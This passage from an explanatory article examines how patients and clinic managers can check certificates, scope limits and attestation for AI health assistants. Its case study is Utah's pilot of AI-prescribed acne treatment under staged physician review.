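|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | The badge names no standard, system or issuer. **Stops here** | Release 4.2, for arranging appointments. **Stops here for triage** | Triage, for adults, in English |
| Who issued it? | Not reached | AIUC, after an audit by a firm that AIUC accredits | An issuer on the phone's list |
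| Is it genuine and current? | Not reached | AIUC confirms it when she asks | The signature, log proof and weekly status statement are valid |
| Is this the assessed system? | Not reached | She has the vendor's word. **Stops here for booking** | The attested software, model and instructions match the certificate |
| What should the user do? | Book online, phone about the dizziness | Allow booking, send symptoms to a nurse | Continue. **Stops at the limits of the test** |

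The patient can't check the certificate because the badge gives her nothing to look up. She can still sensibly use the assistant for things she can easily correct, such as an appointment time, and phone the clinic about her symptoms.

The manager learns much more in an afternoon. The certificate is real, but it doesn't cover triage, so it gives her no reason to let the assistant judge dizziness. It does cover booking, but she can't confirm that the system now running is the one that was assessed. The vendor rents its model from a company that offers no attestation, and nobody recorded the assistant's replies during the assessment, so a statistical test would have nothing to compare today's replies with. She can start recording replies now to detect later changes, and she can insist on a contract clause about model updates, but neither step will tell her whether the model has already changed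 since the assessment.

With the full infrastructure, the patient does nothing. Her phone validates the certificate and the server's attestation report, then compares the measurement in the report with the hash in the certificate. The checks take perhaps a second, and the phone shows no badge afterward.

Now suppose the clinic rewrote the assistant's instructions last night to cut down on same-day appointments, so the hash no longer matches. The phone replaces the symptom box with the nurse's number and a sentence saying the assistant has changed since its safety test. The patient can still move her physiotherapy appointment. The issuer receives a report of the mismatch and can test the new instructions. If they pass, the next patient sees no message.

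Even when everything matches, the certificate can't show whether the assistant is right about a particular patient. Suppose it reports that the assistant sent 97 out of 100 test patients with a dangerous cause of dizziness to urgent care. If one dizzy patient in 20 has such a cause, the certified assistant would wrongly reassure about 1.5 of every 1,000 dizzy patients, and checking the signature or enclave doesn't lower that rate.

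### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Patients in Utah can already try a version of this check. On 5 October 2026, a start-up called Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which an AI system assesses acne and prescribes treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a patient pays a $4.99 subscription, answers questions about her health and uploads photographs of her face in different lighting. The system recommends a treatment, and she checks in every week. Physicians review each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions before it goes to a pharmacy, and review those of the next several hundred patients afterwards.

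The patient can find out exactly what the trial covers because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publishes the signed agreements. Its answers to common questions also describe the limits in plain language, more clearly than most commercial scope lines do. The system may treat mild acne in adults with creams and gels from an approved list. It must not prescribe tablets, and it has to turn away or hand over patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

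She can also confirm who granted the permission by typing in the state's web address herself and finding the page that lists each trial with its signing date, term and a link to the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is with Magic Health, Inc. and a subsidiary, and gives their trading name as "Nolla Health", so she can match it to the app. It runs for 12 months from the day the service opened, but the state can end any such agreement early, so the web page is better evidence that the permission still stands than a saved copy of the contract.

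But this isn't a safety certificate. The contract states that it does not endorse or approve Nolla's AI, and it bars Nolla from implying otherwise in its advertising. Nolla may still make factual statements, so it could presumably advertise that it "operates under an agreement with the State of Utah", which many patients would take as approval.

Her check stops at the running system, as the clinic manager's did. The contract requires reasonable protections against data leaks, including, where applicable, tools that verify the integrity of software. Nolla runs those tools, and the state's published answers describe no way for a patient to learn which version assessed her face. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* says that independent experts verify the AI's behaviour "every day it's in use". The office's director described something more modest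 to KSL, monthly reports in which the company gives the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. The office also says that it verifies the key figures and that outside auditors review records of the system's decisions. This is real oversight, but a monthly report could arrive weeks after a change.

Human physicians fill part of this gap. In the opening stage, two physicians must approve every prescription, so a silent change to the model would have to get past both. Each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the patient can look up in the state's register of licences. She can request a free video consultation with a human physician at any hour. If the treatment harms her, Nolla's terms of service may not exclude its liability.

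The protection weakens as the trial goes on. The office lets physicians stop reviewing prescriptions in advance only after they have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops", cases it should have handed to a person. The office describes hundreds of cases, but only some of them will be hard stops. Even if 300 were and the AI caught them all, it could still miss about 1% of hard stops in the long run. In the final stage, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10%, so a patient may have only a one-in-ten chance that a doctor looks at her prescription. The most useful question she can ask Nolla is whether a physician will review the prescription before she gets it.

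A draft law that the office posted on 24 November would require hospitals to record more of this information. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that, for every AI tool, they would have to write down which version is running, which patients it is for, who may act on its output and who hears about a failure. The draft counts a review as "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient, with enough time and information to reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count, so Nolla's later stages have no meaningful review by this definition. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under an agreement like Nolla's, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

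The draft has no bill number yet, and the office describes it as open to change. It would also go against federal policy, since a US rule taking effect on 28 December ends the requirement that certified health-record systems disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. The Utah draft would require hospitals to obtain that information before deploying a tool. The clinic's manager could then demand the version number from her vendor as a condition of her licence, though the patient would still have to ask the clinic for it.
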